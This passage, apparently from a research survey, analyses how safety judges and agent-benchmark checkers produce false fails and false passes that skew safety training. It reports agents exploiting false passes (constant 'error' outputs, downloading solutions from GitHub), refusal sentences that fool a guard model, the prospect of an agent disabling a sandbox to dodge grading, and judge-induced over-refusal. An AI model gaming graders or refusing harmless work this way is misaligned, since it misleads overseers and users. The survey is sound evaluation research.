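This correction removes false fails but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. For single responses, the observed failure rate $o$ times the precision equals $f(1-m)$, the real failures that the judge caught. The true failure rate is therefore

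$$f = \frac{o \times \text{precision}}{1-m}.$$

If a judge flags 50% of responses and 40% of the flagged responses are harmful, correcting for false positives gives a harmful response rate of 20%. If the judge also misses half of all harmful responses, the true rate is 40%. The audit can't measure the miss rate $m$ because nobody labeled the responses that StrongREJECT passed.

Counting an attack as successful after a single flag also inflates the success rate. A training pipeline could make the same mistake, for example by recording a scenario as failed if the judge flags any of eight runs. With a false-fail rate of 5% per run and independent errors, it would record 34% of scenarios as failed even if the agent never did anything wrong.

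### Informative refusals marked as unsafe

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SARSteer* that their safety judge erred almost entirely in one direction. They were developing a method for making audio models refuse harmful spoken requests. The judge was a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on human safety judgments. To check it, annotators labeled 500 responses from five audio models without seeing which model had produced each response, whether that model had a defense, or what the judge had decided.

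| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People say unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The false-fail rate is 43/314, or 13.7%, and the false-pass rate is 3/186, or 1.6%. Treating the responses as a simple random sample gives 95% intervals of roughly 10% to 18% and 0.5% to 5%, respectively. Overall agreement was 90.8%, which is high but doesn't show the imbalance between the two error rates.

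In all 43 false fails, the model clearly refused, then either explained why the request was dangerous, gave advice on prevention or suggested a legal alternative. Lin and colleagues think the judge marked these responses as failures because of their topic, even though their content was harmless.

In this sample, 37.2% of responses were truly unsafe, the judge flagged 45.2%, and 19% of the flags were false. If the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same while the true failure rate fell to 2%, the judge would still flag 15.4% of responses, and 87% of those flags would be false.

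Lin and colleagues don't break these errors down by harm category, but a bug tied to one style of answer probably affects categories unevenly, because models give informative refusals more often on some subjects than others. Suppose a judge wrongly marks half of all informative refusals as failures and makes no other mistakes. If informative refusals make up 60% of an agent's acceptable runs on phishing and 10% elsewhere, the false-fail rate is 30% for phishing and 5% elsewhere. In the ten-category example, with those rates and a true failure rate of 2%, the worst-graded category received 34% of the training, so a single bug in a shared judge could cause that misallocation.

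### Judges of agent runs

The responses in those two audits were text from chat or audio models. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five judges on 5,219 recorded agent runs from four collections. JEV is a commercial model that returns scores without explanations. All five judges received the same risk scale, which stated that encountering an attack does not mean the agent followed it. The table gives false-fail and false-pass rates for four of the judges, calculated from the paper's reported precision, recall and accuracy.

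| Judge | R-Judge | ATBench500 | TraceSafe | MCPHunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76% / 11% | 78% / 7% | 46% / 31% | 26% / 49% |
| JEV | 8% / 15% | 12% / 1% | 25% / 36% | 17% / 31% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1% / 12% | 2% / 23% | 4% / 40% | 2% / 69% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1% / 21% | <1% / 66% | 1% / 78% | 1% / 86% |

Safety judges can be too strict or too lenient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about three quarters of the safe runs in two collections. Qwen3-Next almost never flagged a safe run, but it missed most of the unsafe ones in three collections.

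These differences are large enough to change how a sampler divides training. Suppose the four collections were risk categories and the agent truly failed 20% of the time in each. With an accurate judge, the proportional rule would give each category 25% of the training. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, it would give 34% to ATBench500 and 13% to MCPHunt. With Qwen3-Next, it would give about half to R-Judge and 11% to MCPHunt.

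Most judges missed more unsafe runs in the collections with longer runs. The median run has 3 steps in R-Judge and 12 in MCPHunt. If run length is the cause, a category of long tasks would tend to look safer than it is. But the collections also differ in subject, format and labeling, so they are an imperfect stand-in for harm categories. Wang and Gao revised the labels for TraceSafe and MCPHunt themselves, and suggest that future studies use independently reviewed labels.

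The fifth judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has a different problem, which is that it often returns no valid verdict. It graded only 151 of the 500 runs in ATBench500, though it was 98.7% accurate on those. The reported figures imply that it graded 135 of the 250 safe runs and only 16 of the 250 unsafe ones. If a training pipeline dropped the missing verdicts, the observed failure rate would be 9%. If it counted them as failures, the rate would be 73%. The true rate was 50%, so how the pipeline handles missing verdicts could affect the sampler more than the judge's accuracy does.

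### Evidence by harm category

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied between individual requests and between HarmBench's harm categories, which include cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised their average accuracy to 70%, although selecting requests by judge accuracy guarantees some increase. The text doesn't state how large the category differences were or whether they came from false fails or false passes, so these results aren't enough to predict which categories a sampler would favor.

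*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on agents. It tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated scenarios, 67 in each of 16 risk categories, and had four language models judge the same runs. Most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of runs overall, but there were large differences between judges in particular categories.

The correction resistance category covers agents that respond too slowly to a correction or only pretend to accept it. Another category covers agents that leave too little evidence for an auditor to trace what went wrong. Llama-4-Maverick, as judge, marked about 85% of runs in each as unsafe, its two highest rates. GPT-5.4 gave both categories relatively low failure rates, below several others that approached 60%. The two judges therefore disagreed on at least a quarter of the runs in each category, and one of them must be wrong each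 time.

The results for one agent, Claude-Haiku-4.5, resemble the ten-category example. Llama-4-Maverick marked 83.6% of its correction-resistance runs as unsafe, compared with an average of 3.6% in the other 15 categories. If a developer trained the agent on these scenarios under the proportional rule, correction resistance would get 61% of the training.

The human check is too small to show which judge is right, so it can't establish whether that would be a mistake. Two people labeled each of 160 runs, or about ten per category if the sample was evenly divided. They agreed with each other on 80.0% of the runs, and GPT-5.4 matched their shared label on 85.2% of those. Jia and colleagues don't report these results by category or by direction of error. Even if they did, a judge that was right on eight of ten runs could have a true accuracy from about 49% to 94%. GPT-5.4 also generated most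 of the scenarios and played the attacker, so it isn't an independent reference.

Judges almost certainly err unevenly across categories, since such large disagreements are hard to explain otherwise. No human-labeled audit of agent runs has enough examples per category to estimate both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

### From false fails to over-refusal

The false fails that Lin and colleagues found could train an agent to refuse without explaining, much as the judge's mistake in the mail scenario trained the agent to stop warning users about attacks. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, would take a further step, and two papers offer some evidence of how it could happen. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning raised two models' success at resisting harmful prompts above 90%, but also made them refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts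 that looked toxic. Its explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the response to similar prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in harmful training examples, which the model learns to associate with refusing. More training on a category would give the model more chances to form such associations.

The claim that false fails lead to over-refusal is still an inference. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on false fails of this kind and then measured how often it refused harmless requests. The two studies above show that safety training can cause over-refusal even without wrong verdicts, so an experiment would need to separate the effect of wrong verdicts from the effect of extra training.

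False fails on harmless requests would encourage refusals more directly. If a judge flags a helpful answer because its subject sounds dangerous, refusing earns a higher safety score. The reward can counteract this, as in *AgentDoG 1.5*, where an agent that refuses a clean task loses its reward. But a sampler that shifted training from clean tasks to malicious requests would weaken that protection.

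Rewarding helpful refusals may work better. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as a safe alternative. Models trained this way shifted from flat refusals toward safe redirection. But the judge that Lin and colleagues audited tends to give this kind of answer a failing grade, so it could penalize a model for improving.

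Developers could also miss over-refusal if they test only ordinary requests. Lin and colleagues paired harmful spoken requests with similar harmless ones, such as asking how to fake a bank statement and how to obtain an official one. One defensive prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate from 62.0% to 90.0% on the harmful requests and from 21.6% to 63.6% on the harmless ones. On a general audio benchmark, refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. These increases came from a prompt rather than from training, and the researchers detected refusals by matching responses against a list of phrases. The list includes the word "avoid", so they probably counted some helpful answers as refusals.

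Among the 12 agents that Jia and colleagues tested, those with fewer unsafe runs tended to make more progress on their tasks. But agents with similarly low rates of unsafe behavior differed considerably in how often they refused when they could have continued safely.

### Judges that accept too much

Some judges make the opposite mistake and pass harmful responses that contain a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, inserted sentences such as "I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful responses without changing the harmful content. WildGuard-7B, a widely used guard model, caught 67.4% of the original harmful responses. Adding a refusal at the start changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of all the harmful responses. Unrelated sentences did this in 0.7% of cases.

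The training data likely explains this effect. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training set are labeled harmless, so a model can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety without checking what follows. Feng and colleagues found a much weaker effect in two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses.

A category graded by such a judge could look solved while the agent was still causing harm. For example, with Qwen3-Next's error rates as a judge on MCPHunt, which tests whether agents move sensitive data where it shouldn't go, an agent that truly failed 40% of the time would have an observed failure rate of about 6%.

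Judges that grade task success raise the same concern. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that language-model judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs by agents operating phones. It warns that training against a permissive judge can produce agents that appear successful while violating the task's constraints.

### Error rates that change with the agent

All these audits measure a judge on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes what the agent writes. The 13.7% false-fail rate in *SARSteer* depends on how often the models gave informative refusals. If training eliminated those refusals, a new audit of the same judge would find almost no false fails. Auditors would have to compare the agent's refusals before and after training to detect the change.

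*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy changes with the model it evaluates, which is another reason to expect a judge's error rates to change during training. If accuracy differs between Llama and Gemma, it may also differ between an agent at the start of training and the same agent thousands of updates later. The audit included attacks that search for outputs a judge will flag, and people didn't consistently find the later outputs more harmful. But those attacks changed the prompts and not the models' weights, so they can't show what a model would learn from the judge.

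False passes are the harder problem because an agent can make a rare one common, as earlier experiments on exploited rewards suggest. Suppose one in 1,000 harmful responses has a feature that always makes the judge pass it. A random sample of 186 harmful responses, the number in *SARSteer*, has only a 17% chance of including such a response. Over 100,000 harmful runs in training, the agent would produce about 100 of them, and the reward could reinforce the feature each time.

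## Audits of agent environments and their checkers

Environment checkers and the simulated tools they rely on can contain bugs, even though an agent can't fool a checker with a reassuring sentence as it can fool a judge. Audits of agent environments have found false fails, false passes, and unusable runs, which can't be judged fairly because the environment is broken or the task is impossible.

For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Those 92 include both false fails and false passes. Two of the benchmarks rely mainly on code to score runs, and two on language-model judges. Some of the code-based checks required an exact final state or one particular sequence of tool calls. Others compared the run with a wrong reference answer or searched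 the agent's message for an exact string.

### False fails among recorded failures

Researchers can estimate how many recorded failures are real by reading a sample of them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. It found 122 real failures, 16 false fails (10.7%) and 7 runs on broken tasks (4.7%). The evidence for the other 5 was unclear.

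| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Failures read | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

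A WebArena checker rejected an agent's answer even though it correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. OSWorld's checkers rejected valid solutions that their designers hadn't anticipated.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Five false fails out of 23 are consistent with a true share of about 10% to 42%, and none out of 24 is consistent with a share of up to 14%. Two language models labeled every run and disagreed about the verdict or the kind of failure on 74 of them. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 runs and 30 others.

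These percentages are shares of recorded failures rather than false-fail rates. About 14% of OSWorld's audited failures were false. If agents had failed 70% of all runs there, the false-fail rate would be about 25%, but if they had failed 30%, it would be about 6%. (Both figures assume no false passes.)

### Success checks that accept wrong outcomes

Dong and colleagues read only failures, so they couldn't find false passes. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) looked for false passes by testing the checkers before running any agent. They used the Banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work for a user while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. Each of its 16 user tasks has a success predicate, a short piece of code that checks whether the agent did what the user asked.

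Li and Zhu tested each predicate on up to six possible final states. One was correct, and in another the agent had done nothing. The rest, where they applied to the task, had a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, a wrong answer or an extra payment the user hadn't requested. A sound predicate passes only the correct state, but four of the 16 accepted at least one wrong state.

| Task | Defect | What passes by mistake |
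|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | A record from before the run can satisfy the check | Doing nothing |
| 11 | The code doesn't check the recipient | Paying the right amount to the wrong account |
| 8 | The code always returns "pass" | Any outcome, including a wrong answer or an extra payment |

All four predicates therefore produce false passes. Li and Zhu repaired three and dropped task 8. Their finding covers one version of the Banking tasks, and they make no claim about the benchmark as a whole.

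These predicates measure usefulness, but the same defects could also distort safety training. If a broken predicate always set the utility score U to 1 in the *AgentDoG 1.5* reward for hidden attacks, the reward would become 0.5 + 0.5S, where S is the safety score. This would remove a protection against over-refusal, because an agent that refused to do anything would earn the full reward of 1, the same as an agent that resisted the attack and finished the job.

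AgentDojo's attack checks can also miss harm. They count an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's specific goal. Li and Zhu also compared each final state with the changes the user's request authorized. Their baseline agent carried out the attacker's goal in 49.6% of 405 attacked runs but made an unauthorized change in 58.3%, so at least 8.7% of runs passed the attack check despite an unauthorized change. Some of these changes may have been ordinary mistakes, such as entering the wrong amount, so whether the runs count as false passes depends on what the designers want to measure.

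The choice also affects how much worse an agent appears to get. Li and Zhu tested SkillOpt, which writes an advice document for the agent based on its earlier runs. SkillOpt raised the attack success rate by 3.4 percentage points and the rate of unauthorized changes by 10.2 points. A sampler that tracked only the attacker's goal would miss most of the increase in unauthorized changes.

### Simulated tools that don't match their documentation

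A checker can work as its designers intended and still give a wrong verdict because a simulated tool is defective. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the documentation of 34 tools in four benchmarks with what each tool's code does. The audit turned each documented promise into a test that a program can run, a method the paper calls an executable-contract audit. It confirmed seven defects in the tools and one in a benchmark's graders.

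The most detailed case comes from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. One of its telecom tools adds mobile data to a phone line. The documentation requires the line to be active, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. In one test, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

Bellibatlu and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark's evaluator would detect this. They altered the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks that use the tool, adding one step to suspend the line before the data purchase and another to reactivate it afterward. With the defective tool, the evaluator gave full reward to all 1,120 altered solutions. After they repaired the tool so that it rejected purchases for suspended lines, the evaluator failed all 1,120.

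The full rewards were false passes, because each run broke a documented rule. The later failures are harder to classify. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the blocked purchase as the correct outcome, which makes these verdicts false fails. But the customer doesn't get the data, so a designer who cares mainly about completing the request might consider the verdicts correct.

An agent trained with the defective tool could learn to ignore whether a line is active and still appear to have mastered the scenario. If developers repaired the tool during training, runs that relied on this habit would start to fail, and a failure-prioritized sampler would select the scenario more often. In this case, the extra practice could help the agent unlearn the habit.

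The 1,120 paths don't show how many tasks the bug affects in practice. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed one path for every task whose reference solution uses the tool, so they knew the number before they ran the test. None of the original reference solutions buys data for a suspended line. An agent exploring during training might do this, but the experiment doesn't measure how often.

The defective graders are in MedAgentBench, which simulates a medical record system. When an agent asks to add something to a record, the environment checks the request's format and replies that the request succeeded, but doesn't change the record. The grader then looks for the success message in the transcript as evidence that the write took place. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but the agent never sees the description.

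This procedure can test whether the agent sent the right request, but not whether that request changed a record. An agent that reread the record to check its work would find the new entry missing and might send the request again. If the grader penalized the extra request, training would discourage the agent from checking.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also examined all 25 AgentDojo tools that change the simulated environment and found that at least five did not match their documentation. One can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't stop it from recurring, although it reports success either way. If an agent called this tool with the right arguments to stop a recurring payment, a checker that inspected the payment would still fail the agent.

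The true number could be higher than five, because the automated part of the audit missed most of the bugs the researchers had planted to test it. The results from the other three benchmarks don't show how common such defects are, partly because the researchers chose two of the four benchmarks after learning of bugs in them.

### Unusable runs that look like failures or successes

Dong and colleagues' seven runs on broken tasks had all been recorded as agent failures. In one, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine, and another showed it a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated users. In another run, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery.

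Automatic construction may make such environments more common. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) used coding agents to turn 200 software applications into environments with more than 10,000 tasks. The agents often used placeholder data, left the software on the wrong screen or declared the work finished without testing it. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added a second agent to inspect screenshots and logs from each environment.

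In safety training, a broken environment can also make an agent look safe, because an agent whose tools don't work can't do much harm. Li and Zhu saw this with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that reuses instructions from earlier successful runs. The instructions were in a format designed for another benchmark, which disrupted the banking agent's tool calls. Its task success rate fell from 74.1% to 31.9%, and the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 19.5%.

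When Li and Zhu removed only the incompatible format, task success rose to 75.6% and attack success rose to 57.5%. The agent encountered the planted instructions in only 29.9% of attacked runs with the broken format, compared with 90.9% after the repair. The bug therefore made ordinary tasks look harder and attacks look less dangerous.

This could skew a sampler that allocates training in proportion to attack success. Suppose ten equally sized categories each have a true failure rate of 57.5%, but the broken format lowers one category's observed rate to 19.5%. The sampler would then give that category 3.6% of the training instead of 10%.

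### Environment defects found during training

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe environment defects found before and during a training run at their company, General Reasoning. The company trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. The researchers audited recorded runs every one to three days and merged 305 fixes into 114 environment code repositories.

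The table lists some of the defects they fixed and the number of repositories each one affected. A repository can appear in more than one row. The last column is an interpretation of how each defect would affect verdicts.

| Defect | Repositories | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The environment revealed answers, scoring rubrics or hidden tests | 60 | False pass |
| Crashes, stalls or resource limits ended runs | 49 | Unusable run |
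| Misgrading or broken tasks | 34 | Any of the three |
| The environment blocked honest work or hid its results | 23 | Mostly false fail |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 | False pass |
| The agent used existing software when it had to build its own | 15 | False pass |
| A judge timed out or returned no verdict | 11 | Unusable run |

The 34 repositories with misgrading or broken tasks had problems such as swapped arguments, wrong units, wrong reference answers and tasks that no agent could pass. The table counts a repository whether it needed one fix or many, so it doesn't show how many runs got a wrong verdict.

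Zarov and colleagues distinguish lost runs, which training code can retry or drop, from false zeros, which the environment returns by mistake and the optimizer treats as real outcomes. They also point out that false zeros correlate with the agent's behavior, so they bias learning as well as adding noise. For example, if a grader returned zero whenever a long solution exceeded its time limit, the agent would learn to write shorter solutions.

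Even one false zero can strongly affect the update. In the groups of 16 runs that Zarov and colleagues used, a lone zero gets an advantage of −3.87, compared with −2.65 in a group of eight.

Dropping failed grading attempts can create another loophole. Zarov and colleagues considered making the grader raise an error whenever its security sandbox failed, but rejected this design because an agent could then disable the sandbox to avoid being graded.

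The agents exploited several false passes. In one environment, the task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 runs ended with exactly that score. In a coding environment, the researchers removed the correct solutions from the project's version history, but 24 of 66 runs in a later audit had downloaded the project or its solution from GitHub. Those runs averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

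Avalon-M1 doesn't test failure-prioritized training. Its sampler chose environments mainly by how quickly their rewards were changing, much like the progress rule. Within each environment, it favored tasks whose runs had large advantages, so a task that always failed would get low priority.

This sampler could still favor a task with occasional false zeros. Runs of a mastered task normally have advantages of zero, but one false zero in 16 runs raises the average absolute advantage to 0.48. The sampler would then rank the misgraded task above other mastered tasks, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

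### Selection by failure in SWE-bench Verified

The clearest measurement of the effects of selecting tasks by model failure comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, then hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the flawed ones.

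OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. The company selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected other working solutions. In 26, the tests required features that the description didn't mention. The other 7 had a mix of flaws.

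In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't include that name. A model that solved the problem correctly but gave its function another name would fail, and being better at programming wouldn't prevent this false fail.

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems that o3 struggled with, so a problem picked at random from that group has a 59.4% chance of being flawed. For a problem picked at random from the full set of 500, the chance is at least 16.4%, and it could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

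The ratio between these figures is 3.6, which is the largest possible enrichment from selecting by failure because it assumes that none of the other 362 problems is flawed. If 10% of them were flawed, 23.6% of the full set would be flawed and the ratio would be 2.5. If 30% were, the ratio would be 1.6. Some enrichment is likely, because a problem whose tests reject most correct solutions is hard to solve consistently.

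Flawed problems can also make up most of a strong model's failures, as the earlier Bayes calculation predicts. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If that model had failed all 82 flawed problems, they would have accounted for about 86% of its failures.

Models could pass some flawed tests because they had seen the projects during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Reinforcement learning on such a problem would reward remembering the project and discourage correct solutions that used other names.

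OpenAI was auditing a coding benchmark, not choosing training tasks. The audit supports the claim that selecting problems by failure can concentrate bad checkers, but it doesn't show how training on those problems would affect a model or whether safety environments have a similar share of flaws.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, reports that a later OpenAI audit found flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

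The unaudited part of SWE-bench Verified may also contain tests that accept wrong solutions, because selecting problems by failure tends to miss those that are too easy to pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such tests by having a language model write incorrect solutions and running them against the existing tests. The tests for 14 of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified problems accepted at least one incorrect solution, as did the tests for 4 of 16 problems from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments.

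Rajan also compared the results of 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for difficulty, the pass rate was about 14 percentage points higher on the 14 problems with weak tests than on the other 35. This gap is consistent with models benefiting from false passes, but all 134 submissions faced the same 49 problems, so another difference between the two groups of problems could explain part of it.

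Adding stricter tests can cause the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the incorrect solutions, then ran each test on the known correct solution. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, the correct solution failed 65. Without this check, the repair would have replaced false passes with false fails, and a failure-prioritized sampler would have trained more on the newly broken problems.

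## Telling a hard category from a broken grader

A high observed failure rate in a category can mean that the agent is bad at it or that the grader is broken, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The difficulty scores in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) have the same ambiguity. The paper fits a score to each task from the results of many agents. The scores match those results well, but the paper warns that they may also reflect whether the task is feasible, how strict its grading is, and noise. Someone has to look at the runs to separate these causes, and there are three main ways to do that.

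| Check | Procedure | Finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second grader | Regrade the same runs with a differently built grader, and have people read the conflicts | Errors that only one grader makes | Errors that both make | One more verdict per run, plus some reading |
| Failure audit | Read a random sample of recorded failures | False fails | False passes | About 10 readings per category |
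| Spot check | Read a random sample of all runs | Common errors of both kinds | Rare errors | 30 to 300 readings per category |

### Regrading with a second grader

A developer regrades perhaps 100 recent runs from each category with a second grader. In the categories with the highest share of disagreements, people then read the runs on which the two graders disagree, because a disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong.

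Suppose the agent produces 100 safe runs of the mail scenario and warns the user about the planted instruction in 30 of them. A judge that mistakes warnings for compliance fails those 30. If the second grader is an environment checker that records where the reset link went, it passes all 100, and reading a few of the 30 conflicts reveals the bug. If the second grader is another judge with the same flaw, it fails the same 30 runs, so there are no conflicts and the 30% failure rate looks real.

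Most pairs of graders fall between these extremes. Two pass-or-fail graders disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on a fraction $e$ of runs, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they disagree on a fraction

$$d = 2e(1-e)(1-\rho).$$

If two graders each have an error rate of $e = 0.3$, they disagree on 42% of runs when their errors are independent, 17% when the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and none when it is 1.

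Correlations of that size are common among language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation:

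$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. On 22 of the 51 items, the judges did not all choose the same wrong answer, so a disagreement check could catch those cases. With pass-or-fail verdicts, judges that are all wrong always agree, so the check would miss every such case.

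Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different model families, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

These tasks are far from agent safety, and several of the models are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better response in each of 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.37 independent judges. Their majority vote was no more accurate than the average judge.

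Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.96 to 3.11 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3%, even though the small models were slightly less accurate individually. The improvement likely came from the models making different mistakes.

But a low measured correlation doesn't guarantee that judges are independent. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness shared by some of ten judges. As they increased the share of affected pairs to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. By the formula, the panel went from being equivalent to 3.4 independent judges to 6.0, even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. They recommend checking any panel against a small set of trusted labels. Their methods for combining votes needed about 100 of them.

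For an agent, the best second grader is probably a different kind from the first. A judge could be paired with code that inspects the outbox, since the code can't misread a warning the way a judge can. Both may still reach the wrong verdict if a simulated mail tool reports success without sending anything, so people should also read some runs on which the graders agree.

### Reading recorded failures

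In a failure audit, a developer randomly picks about ten runs from one category that the grader marked as failures. Someone who hasn't seen the grader's explanation compares each run with the written standard and decides whether it really failed.

Reviewers who know that every run they are reading failed may look harder for a fault. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of bioengineering questions, avoided this in its audit. It shuffled together 20 questions that few or no models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly, and did not tell the reviewers which was which. A failure audit can do the same by mixing in some passes. Testing the reviewers also helps. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired labelers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples with known labels.

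In the ten-category example, about 94% of the tenth category's recorded failures are false once the true failure rate falls to 2%. Someone who reads ten of them then has a 98% chance of finding at least eight false failures, which is hard to miss. Early in training, when the true rate is 40%, only 31% of the recorded failures are false. Someone who reads ten at that stage has a 13% chance of finding no more than one false failure, so an early audit can make the grader look acceptable.

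A failure audit can also show that the failures a grader flags are mostly real. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measured how often agents take unauthorized shortcuts. Its scoring code flagged 84 of 1,680 runs by ten models, and the researchers added two more after review. A model-assisted audit of all 86 supported the verdict in 83 cases and found a mismatch between the score and the record of the run in the other three. If an audit gave similar results for a category with a high failure rate, the sampler would be right to favor that category.

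A failure audit can't find false passes, because runs that the grader passed never enter the sample. In the earlier example, where the agent truly fails 40% of the time and the grader misses 90% of those failures, every recorded failure is real. The audit therefore finds no grader errors, even though 37.5% of the runs the grader passed are real failures.

The human labeling in *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out unflagged responses to save effort, which created this blind spot. Most attacks fail and most unflagged responses are plain refusals, so reading them would have used up the labeling budget on cases where the judge and people agree.

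Automated audits can have the same gap. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-fail rate during math training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the checker's rejections. Suppose the checker passes 800 of 1,000 runs, and the model rechecks 20 of the 200 rejections and overturns 6. There are then probably about 60 false fails in total. The method treats all 800 passes as correct, so it estimates a false-fail rate of 60/860, or 7.0%. But if 300 of the passes were really failures, only 560 runs were acceptable, and the rate should be 60/560, or 10.7%. The method therefore misses false passes, and they make its estimate of the false-fail rate too low.

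### Spot checks and the rule of three

A spot check uses a random sample of a category's runs, drawn from both passes and failures. The reader grades each run without seeing the grader's verdict, then compares the two.

Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If the grader is wrong on a fraction $e$ of runs, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent runs is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $e$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

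$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-e) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $e$, $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$, so $e \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three.

| Runs read without finding an error | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Smaller samples give very little information. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeats agent tasks and counts the runs in which the agent does damage. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, the 95% intervals for the damage rate extend up to 36.9%, and for those with none in 16 runs, up to 20.6%. (These intervals are two-sided, so their upper limits are slightly higher than the table's one-sided bounds.) One task caused damage in 4 of 32 runs. If its true rate is 4 in 32, eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time.

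The rule also assumes the runs are independent, so a spot check should take one run from each of many scenarios. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on the same problem. At that correlation, 32 runs, eight from each of four scenarios, carry about as much information as $32/(1+7\times 0.53) \approx 7$ independent runs.

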